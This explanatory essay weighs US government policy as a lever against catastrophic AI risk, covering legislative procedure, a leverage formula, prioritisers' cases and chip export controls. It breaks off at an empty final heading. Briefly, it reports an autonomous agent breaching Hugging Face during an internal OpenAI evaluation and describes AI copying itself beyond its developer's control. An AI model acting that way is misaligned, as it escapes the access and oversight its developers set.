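# US government policy as a way to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI: the case for it and the objections

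## What does it mean to call US policy a high-leverage target?

US policy on advanced AI consists of the statutes, agency rules, presidential orders, spending and informal pressure that the federal government uses to influence how companies build and release AI systems. Some of the people and organisations that study where money or careers do the most good rank it among the best ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on this basis, opens with the claim that the US government "may be the single most important actor for shaping how AI develops".

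Leverage is the reduction in risk that one can expect from one more unit of money or work. It differs from importance, because a government can matter enormously to an outcome and still barely respond to one more donor or congressional staffer. The case for working on US policy therefore has to show that the work has high leverage as well as that the government is important, and leverage is harder to show. Judging it takes some knowledge of the dangers of AI and more knowledge of how government works.

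### The catastrophes at issue

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause such harm, for instance when a group uses a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. This might happen if a system copied itself onto machines its developer did not know about. Competition over AI could also lead to conflict between states, for example if a government bombed a rival's data centres because it feared falling permanently behind.

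The evidence for these risks is uneven. On misuse, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert assessment, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* adds that the assessment found substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities raise real-world risk, since making such weapons involves practical barriers. The press release also reports that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Loss of control has at least a small-scale precursor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that an autonomous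 agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. The fear of war over AI rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

Each danger calls for different tools. For misuse, 80,000 Hours suggests liability rules and insurance; for conflict, international agreements and conditions on access to advanced chips; and for AI takeover, mandatory safety evaluations and research funding. A law that greatly reduced one of these dangers might do nothing about the others, so "US policy" is too broad to have a single level of leverage.

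### How Congress makes a statute

A statute begins as a bill. The same text has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, usually after a committee in each chamber has approved it, and then goes to the president to sign or reject. Only Congress can make binding national law in this way. A statute binds companies and agencies and displaces conflicting state laws. A president's order cannot override it, and only another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional can undo it. Legislation appeals to people worried about AI because it is durable, but it is hard to pass.

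In the House, a simple majority can pass a bill. Senate rules give a simple majority no motion to end debate and move to a vote, so a minority can block a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. The Senate can end a filibuster through a process called cloture, which the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes. Sixteen senators present a motion to end debate, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. If three-fifths of all senators agree (normally 60 of 100), at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. Most bills can require cloture twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

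Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that a senator today can simply object, without making a marathon speech, and that 41 senators can stop a bill the other 59 support. Often the threat is enough, because a majority leader with a crowded calendar may never call the bill up, and sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid a fight. Bills on spending and taxes can pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes, but strict limits govern their contents, and a requirement that companies test AI models is not obviously a budget measure. A Senate majority could also end the 60-vote rule for legislation by setting a new precedent (the "nuclear option"), as Democrats did for most presidential nominees in 2013.

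The president can still veto a bill that passes the Senate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* lists 112 overrides against 2,596 vetoes up to December 2024, or about 4%. The House Clerk's page *Presidential Vetoes (1789 to Present)* adds that a veto threat can change a bill's contents well before it reaches the White House.

Because stand-alone bills rarely get through all this, sponsors try to attach their measures to a bill that Congress passes almost every year, often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the NDAA has passed every year for the last half century. In early December 2026, she reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chip-making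 equipment to China. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent the bills needed to enter the package, though they were not yet law. A year earlier, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a similar measure from the NDAA. Attaching a measure to the NDAA avoids a separate floor fight but gives more people a chance to block it, and 80,000 Hours warns that good ideas often emerge diluted or late, if at all.

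### Rules, orders and softer instruments

Congress seldom settles technical details itself and instead delegates authority to agencies, which write the rules. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides through such rules which chips American companies may sell to which foreign buyers. A valid rule has the same legal force as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. An agency normally publishes a proposal and its legal basis, takes public comments for at least 30 days, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. The agency can skip the comment stage when delay would harm the public interest or when the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function.

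The president has a large say in agency rules. Most agencies send their significant rules before publication to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks the costs and benefits and whether the rule fits the president's preferences. After publication, the agency can repeal the rule by the procedure used to issue it, a court can vacate it as arbitrary or as exceeding the agency's authority, and Congress can overturn it by joint resolution or forbid the agency to spend money enforcing it. The limit on the agency's authority matters most for AI. To make frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) submit to safety tests, officials need a statute that grants that power, or a reading of an existing one that will hold up in court.

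Presidents can move faster. George W. Bush signed an order freezing the assets of designated terrorist organisations 12 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an executive order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts can review whether an order meets that condition. Congress can nullify an order that relies on delegated power, and a later president can generally revoke any order, so executive orders are the least durable of the binding instruments.

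Government also influences AI without commanding anyone. It buys its own AI infrastructure, for which the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion in its fiscal year 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development across all fields, according to 80,000 Hours. It tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. White House staff also use persuasion, such as when they broker a compromise between agencies or press a company to act. The president proposes budgets, Congress sets them, and agency officials decide much of the rest. But a contract binds only the firm that signs it, and a test result by itself doesn't oblige anyone to withhold a model. The next budget or administration can end any of these efforts,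 and a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when its interests change.

### Leverage as a product of factors

The claim about leverage now comes down to some arithmetic. Take a particular policy and one more unit of effort, say $10 million of advocacy. Then

leverage = (R × A × T) − H

where:

- R is the risk that the policy would remove if Washington adopted and enforced it, in basis points of the probability of catastrophe (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point);
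- A is the increase in the chance of adoption that the extra effort brings about;
- T is the chance that the policy, once adopted, takes effect before the danger arrives and then lasts as long as the danger does;
- H is the harm to expect from the same effort, also in basis points, whether through a badly drafted law or a political backlash.

Tractability and neglectedness, two terms that prioritisers often use, belong mainly under A. Tractability is how much additional effort changes the outcome. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into a problem, and it matters because the first competent advocate for a bill will usually improve its prospects more than the hundredth. If a bill would pass anyway, A is close to zero, however good the bill is.

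The figures below are invented round numbers. They show how the factors combine and are not estimates of anything.

| Invented case | R | A | T | R × A × T | H | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 2% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Congress hardly responds | 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Law comes too late or soon falls | 100 | 2% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
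| Law does little | 5 | 2% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Five times the stakes, Congress hardly responds | 500 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the starting case, $10 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 basis points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is why small probabilities can interest prioritisers. If A is 0.1 percentage points instead of two, the benefit falls to a twentieth of its original size, which is less than the harm. Even multiplying the stakes by five then barely brings the total back above zero. An argument that focuses on how much a good law would achieve, with little about whether anyone can get it enacted, therefore omits most of the calculation.

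The table's negative totals are rough because it holds H fixed. The expected damage from a bad law falls if the law is unlikely to pass, while a backlash against the campaign can happen either way. Raising one of the other factors can also lower another. A more demanding bill has a higher R and, usually, a lower A. Attaching it to the NDAA may raise A but reduce R somewhat. An executive order can be quick but impermanent, and T requires both speed and permanence. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

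A is also the hardest factor to estimate, because policy changes in jumps. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after September 11. In such a policy window, a short period in which a previously impossible measure becomes possible, years of preparation that seemed wasted can produce results all at once. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, has said that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if they were judged by whether their policies were adopted. That record is consistent with either high or very low average leverage, depending on how large the rare successes are. Even if the total is positive, another use of the next dollar may score higher.

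### The position in early December 2026

As of December 4, 2026, there appears to be no binding federal statute on frontier AI safety. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an article from a policy-software company, described the FRONTIER Act as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, and nothing since suggests that Congress has enacted it or a substitute. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills across both chambers. On December 4, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation, and the main agreement between the White House and the companies was a voluntary accord from September. Bills that have not passed when the present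 Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers but will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and President Trump will keep his veto until January 2029. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

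## Why do some prioritisers rank it highly?

Prioritisers compare causes and interventions to decide where money or careers do the most good. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving, which directs philanthropic grants, are two prioritisers that favour work on US policy, though in different ways and to different degrees. Neither has published a figure for what an extra dollar spent on US policy would achieve.

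### Who makes the claim

80,000 Hours first made the case in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), after talking to three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several outside advisers and AI researchers. It described the government as "likely to be a key actor" in how society develops and uses advanced AI. The July 2023 revision adds that, for its American readers, AI policy "may be one of the most impactful career opportunities currently available".

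The wording has since become stronger. By November 2025 the government was described as possibly "the single most important actor", and 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, calls it "likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world". The second claim is narrower, since the leading regulator could still matter less than the companies it regulates. The review recommends the career to people well suited to it, and describes its own investigation as medium-depth.

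Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. It funds AI governance because it thinks AI systems could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on January 25, 2026, invited work in six areas: government policy, company practices, international governance, law, technical tools for governance, and analysis of how the risks might unfold. For government policy, it wanted proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. US policy is only part of AI governance, so this funding is weaker evidence of a high ranking than 80,000 Hours' explicit recommendation.

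Coefficient Giving also expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026, but moved staff time away from open calls and towards finding gaps itself. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a diversified approach to AI with no single theory of how to make it go well. He warns that AI giving as a whole might not rise dramatically in 2026, because building new organisations takes so much of the grantmakers' time. According to the letter, giving to technical research on AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

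The organisation has also hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to start a public policy team. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* argues that one landmark law or treaty is unlikely to be enough. He wants to build institutions that can change course as the facts change, and to have policies drafted before a crisis creates demand for them. One such institution would be a stronger CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Watney estimates that a fully capable CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, and says it doesn't exist because of inertia, competing priorities and low political salience. If he is right, a persistent advocate could achieve a lot for little money. But the failure of such a cheap and uncontroversial idea might equally mean that Washington hardly responds to advocates on this subject.

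Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists advice on AI policy careers among the things the foundation supported, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent confirmation.

### Power, expertise and trust

Prioritisers start with the US government's unusual powers. The government can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require companies to give its contracts priority. It also has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain. These powers make the government important, but they don't show how much people can influence it, so the prioritisers add three claims about how it works from the inside.

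One reason is that few people in government both understand advanced AI and worry about catastrophe. In 2023, 80,000 Hours reported that at every national security and technology conference it had attended, speakers had complained about the government's lack of AI expertise. It considered government work more neglected than policy work at the leading AI companies. The gap has probably narrowed, given the number of AI bills now before Congress, but in its newer guide 80,000 Hours still finds too few people with both technical and policy knowledge. However, much of the demand it described was for AI engineers, and an agency can fill those posts without giving any more attention to catastrophic risk.

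Another reason is that decision-makers defer to people they trust. Members of Congress cover too many subjects to master, so they rely on staff and outside experts for facts and often for priorities. 80,000 Hours concludes that even people in fairly junior roles can make a big difference. This is plausible for details that nobody powerful cares about, but less convincing when a proposal threatens a large industry, because companies also employ trusted experts. Staff support can also fall short. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, recalls that a few members and many staff pushed for a full assessment of catastrophic risk in two early congressional reports on AI. The final texts mentioned existential risk only in footnotes that dismissed it for lack of rigorous evidence.

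The prioritisers also think that implementation often limits progress more than a lack of ideas does. Somebody has to draft language that survives a court challenge, settle disputes between agencies and turn a broad instruction into an enforceable rule. 80,000 Hours uses the opioid epidemic to illustrate the danger of poor implementation. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. Since officials could have carried out those laws perfectly and still missed the fentanyl, the example suggests a slightly different point, that AI laws need room for revision and that people inside government need to notice when the threat has changed.

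AI safety has already produced an example of such a reversal. Watney writes that two or three years ago most specialists wanted to include alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) in the data used to train models, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. If a statute had required the earlier practice, developers would still have to follow it even though it now looks like a mistake.

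A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, speaking for himself, said that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view, and that public argument was only a small part of the work. He tentatively offered as examples the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and some technical research. His claim reasonably counters the idea that publicity alone changes policy. It is weaker support for working on US policy in particular, because Europeans wrote the code and companies wrote their own policies. We also can't tell from a list of successes how many other people worked quietly for years and achieved nothing.

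### How much can one official change?

80,000 Hours bases its view that individuals can have influence partly on interviews with mid-level and senior federal employees. Most of them could describe a large good effect they had had, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or saving the public hundreds of millions, but 80,000 Hours could not check these accounts. The interviewees also said they more often did good by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making something remarkable happen. If this holds for AI, some of the most useful work will produce no statute or programme, and outsiders will struggle to measure it.

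80,000 Hours also roughly calculates the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, per person at different levels of seniority. The Senior Executive Service is the top tier of the career civil service, just below presidential appointees.

| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person per year, as published | The same, recalculated from $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
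| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The last column is there because the published figures don't match the stated method. The article gives the discretionary budget as $1.2 trillion, but its results correspond to about $1.7 trillion. This difference matters less than the method's other limits. 80,000 Hours calls the method more of an upper bound on average influence, since it counts the same dollar for the appointee, the senior executive and the staff below. It guesses that the results greatly overstate the influence of junior people and understate that of senior ones. Nearly all of this money also has nothing to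 do with catastrophic risk from AI, while some of the most valuable decisions, such as negotiating an agreement between rivals, might cost very little. The table makes it plausible that some officials have great influence, but it doesn't show how much of that influence a newcomer concerned about AI would acquire.

How many newcomers would be useful? 80,000 Hours thinks at least 20 senior offices are likely to be involved in decisions on advanced AI, and would like each to have someone who knows the subject. It supposes that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role:

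20 posts ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants

Both inputs are judgements. The calculation also gives the number of people needed to fill the posts, not the value of each person's career. An entrant's expected contribution is the chance of reaching a post multiplied by the difference they would make there, compared with whoever would otherwise hold it. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how far concern about the long-term effects of AI would lead someone to make better decisions than a typical talented official. If such concern makes hardly any difference, 200 careers would achieve very little. 80,000 Hours adds that the calculation leaves out what the entrants could have done elsewhere, and that each extra person would add less as the field grew.

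### The case for Congress

These arguments apply to many parts of the government. Green-Lowe made a narrower argument about Congress in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many prioritisers. He was then raising money for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding safety law. He argued that only Congress was both strong enough to override companies worth billions of dollars and durable enough that a victory today would still matter when dangerous systems arrive.

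Green-Lowe reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, whereas Congress rarely repeals its own laws. Voluntary standards fail if a single developer refuses to join or breaks its word, and he cites OpenAI's broken promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. State laws bind companies, but Congress can override them, and federal politicians can pressure governors. States may also lack the resources to match AI companies. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million.

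The centre's model bill required private audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a small federal office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate. It also covered legal liability, reporting on large purchases of AI chips, and emergency powers against a system escaping human control. Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass it in any particular year. He wanted staff to know and trust the proposal by the time Congress felt pressure to act. He thought the movement had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023 because it had neither a concrete bill nor a network to promote one.

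His comparison of institutions is mostly sound, although it may understate what states can do. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, and these laws impose some duties on frontier developers, mainly to disclose safety plans and incidents. His argument is weakest on A, the term in the leverage formula for how much additional advocacy raises the chance of a statute. He makes a good case that a statute would last, but says much less about A. Durability would also be a drawback if the first federal AI statute were weak or mistaken, because Congress's reluctance to repeal laws would keep it in place.

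The centre's record is hard to interpret. With about six full-time staff on average, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress. A former staff member writes of the centre's impact, in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, that "we don't really know". The centre has since closed for lack of funding, which the former staff member attributes partly to hasty hiring and internal disagreement, and partly to funders who set a very high bar for advocacy.

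### What the advocates concede

80,000 Hours expects the median person who works on AI policy to have little social impact. It recommends the work because a few very large successes could raise the average. Each of those successes would require five conditions: an official is in the right place at the right time, the official has the foresight to act well, AI carries large stakes, the coordination problem is solvable but unlikely to solve itself, and some decisions have effects that are hard to reverse. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding (an invented figure), all five would hold about 3% of the time.

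This is a coherent reason to recommend a career if the successes are large enough. As with the think tanks, though, a long run of failures would not show whether they are, and people in these jobs may not find out either. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours warns that it can be hard to tell whether a policy one helped to enact was beneficial, and rates the risk of accidental harm as higher than in most other governance careers.

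80,000 Hours generally advised people in 2023 to take a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. The companies it named were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. It argued that companies were likely to matter more to AI development in the near term, and that each senior person at a company had more influence because there were fewer of them. It added that someone who started at a company could move into government later without much difficulty.

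That advice now looks out of date, although 80,000 Hours does not seem to have withdrawn it explicitly. The old article refers readers to the November 2025 guide for its current analysis. The guide recommends five types of institution (the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups) but doesn't compare Washington with the companies. The 2026 review doesn't repeat the preference either. 80,000 Hours originally said that government might become the better place to work if it took a more active part in AI development. Anyone who cites the 2023 article for the importance of US policy should mention that it ranked company jobs higher.

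### Is the danger large and near?

The arguments so far rest on an assumption about the size of the danger. In the previous section's invented starting case, a policy removed 100 basis points of risk and the work had a leverage of 0.80. If the danger were a tenth as large, the policy would remove only 10 basis points. The expected benefit would fall from 1.00 to 0.10, while the expected harm would stay at 0.20, so the work would do more harm than good in expectation. People who think AI catastrophe is unlikely can accept everything above about Congress and officials and still rank the work low.

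*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that the danger is smaller. They expect AI to change society deeply but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A model can improve in months, while organisations may need years to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and production. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, since people can limit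 its access, monitor it and shut it off. They regard catastrophe from an AI system pursuing its own goals as speculative, though they do not rule it out.

They would put much of the defence against misuse outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud. They therefore favour resilience, meaning that society should become better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. They want better evidence about how people use AI, stronger defences and more technical expertise in government. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers because they think this would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

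So US policy would still matter if the essay is right. A licensing scheme, or the power to block releases that Green-Lowe wanted, would be less valuable and could even do more harm than good, but the case for a competent CAISI would remain largely intact. Watney, who takes catastrophic risk seriously and thinks very rapid progress is possible, arrives at nearly the same list. He borrows a comparison with fire safety, which owes more to building codes, detectors and insurance than to safer matches.

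When others doubt that AI will keep advancing quickly, people who fear catastrophe point to the last few years. Watney accepts that real-world bottlenecks could slow AI. The data needed for many expert tasks doesn't exist in a usable form, and scientific progress may depend more on the capacity to run experiments than on intelligence. Yet people had plausible reasons to expect a slowdown in each of the past three years, and almost every relevant measure of AI progress kept rising. Berger was sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI risk and kept half-expecting progress to slow. In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, he says that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He cites METR, a group that measures how long a software task AI systems can complete. The newest models were starting to become too capable for its tests to measure.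 He also admits in a footnote that extrapolating from recent success is how bubbles form.

This evidence counts against anyone who expected AI capabilities to stall. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about adoption. A model can do very well on tests while most hospitals and factories barely change. AI companies' use of their own systems is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Berger mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped build another of the company's products. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, progress there does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. The Hugging Face breach is a similar problem, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests and slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. But the breach was very far from a catastrophe, and better containment of tests is the sort of ordinary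 control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Watney also replies that preparing for a danger doesn't require a forecast that it will happen, since people buy fire extinguishers without expecting their houses to burn down. He quotes the researcher Joel Becker, who puts the chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at more than 10%. Such AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but a chance of that size is enough to justify preparation. How much preparation it justifies depends on the drawbacks of each policy. At $84 million a year, CAISI is cheap enough to be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right. If they are right, a federal power to block new models would do far more harm by delaying benefits and concentrating power, so its supporters need stronger evidence that the danger is large and that blocking models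 would reduce it.

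## How much of frontier AI can US law reach, and what about China?

The case for working on US policy depends on the US government being able to regulate the companies and control the hardware that matter most. It can certainly regulate the leading American developers. It also has strong control over AI chips, although that control partly relies on foreign factories and governments. It has no direct authority over Chinese developers, who are only months behind. A rule that binds only American companies might therefore reduce some dangers only briefly and, its opponents say, let China take the lead.

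### Which developers US law binds

| Developers | Home | What gives US law a hold on them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | United States | Incorporation, most staff, most computing power, many customers |
| Google DeepMind | London, with an American parent, Alphabet | The parent company, American staff, Google's data centres, American customers |
| Mistral | France | American-designed chips and any business in the United States |
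| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance | China | American-designed chips, including rented ones, and any business in the United States |

The companies in the first row would find it hard to escape a federal statute. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon. All five suppliers are American too, so Congress could regulate a developer directly or through the company that rents it chips. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would still need those suppliers and want American customers.

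Google DeepMind is a more complicated case because much of its research happens in Britain. Congress can impose duties on Alphabet and set conditions on what it releases or hosts in the United States. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a bill meant to cover training or testing in London would need to say so explicitly. Britain can also regulate DeepMind, which makes DeepMind the only leading Western developer over which a second government has comparable authority.

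US law can restrict some of what Chinese AI companies use and sell, but it can't directly control what they build. Congress could bar a Chinese model from American app stores and cloud services, but the company could keep training it in Hangzhou or Beijing.

### The chip supply chain

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the United States. A chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Malaysian buyer may never enter the country, so the US government regulates the sale through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* brings a foreign-made item under US export regulations if the item is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the factory that makes it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment, which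 is why the rule extends so far. Whether the sale of a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use, and some sales qualify for an exception.

**Design.** US law reaches chip design directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to chips from Nvidia, and much of the rest to chips from Google and Amazon. The main exception is Huawei, which designs its Ascend chips in China.

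Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to some foreign-made chip-making equipment (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). It exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, so the US depends mainly on allies to restrict China's access to these machines. Their controls matter because Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. Without such machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, probably can't get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, and its transistors will stay about half as dense as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader.

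**Fabrication.** TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to its factories but does not guarantee control over where the chips go. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Until last month, manufacturers could also clear some advanced chips for Chinese designers by certifying the sale themselves. A Commerce Department rule of November 16 ended that, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu.

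**Memory.** AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to supply it with data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and Micron, an American company, makes some in Japan and Taiwan. The December 2024 rule restricted exports of some of this memory, and US law applies to the Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule. Epoch AI considers memory the tightest current limit on Huawei. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

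**Cloud.** Cloud customers can use chips without possessing them. US law applies directly to American cloud companies, and the November rule extends it to many foreign ones through the chips they buy. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Existing providers have ninety days to get licences. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could become a large loophole. It also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent computing power there, though ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this.

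Tarun Chhabra, who represented Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the geography of the supply chain mostly supports it. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he describes this control as an advantage that the United States shares with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

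China also has some leverage over the chip supply chain. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, and it has about 90% of the rare earths needed for semiconductors, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's vulnerability to a shock in chip supplies at 2.7 times that of the United States.

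### Shares of computing power

The apparent size of the American lead in computing power depends on whether one counts chips by location, ownership or access.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which used the same data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

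Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

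The computing power Chinese developers can access is probably the best measure of what they can do, and it gives the highest estimate. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Watney used to work, counted domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on the study, gives a total equivalent to 4.6 million H100s now and 8.8 million in 2027, of which American designs would supply about 65%. Even the larger total is modest by American standards, since Nvidia alone will probably ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026.

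The gap is also visible between individual data centres. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

So the premise that the United States holds the decisive ground is largely right about hardware. It is less secure about the models themselves.

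### How far behind are the models that US law can't reach?

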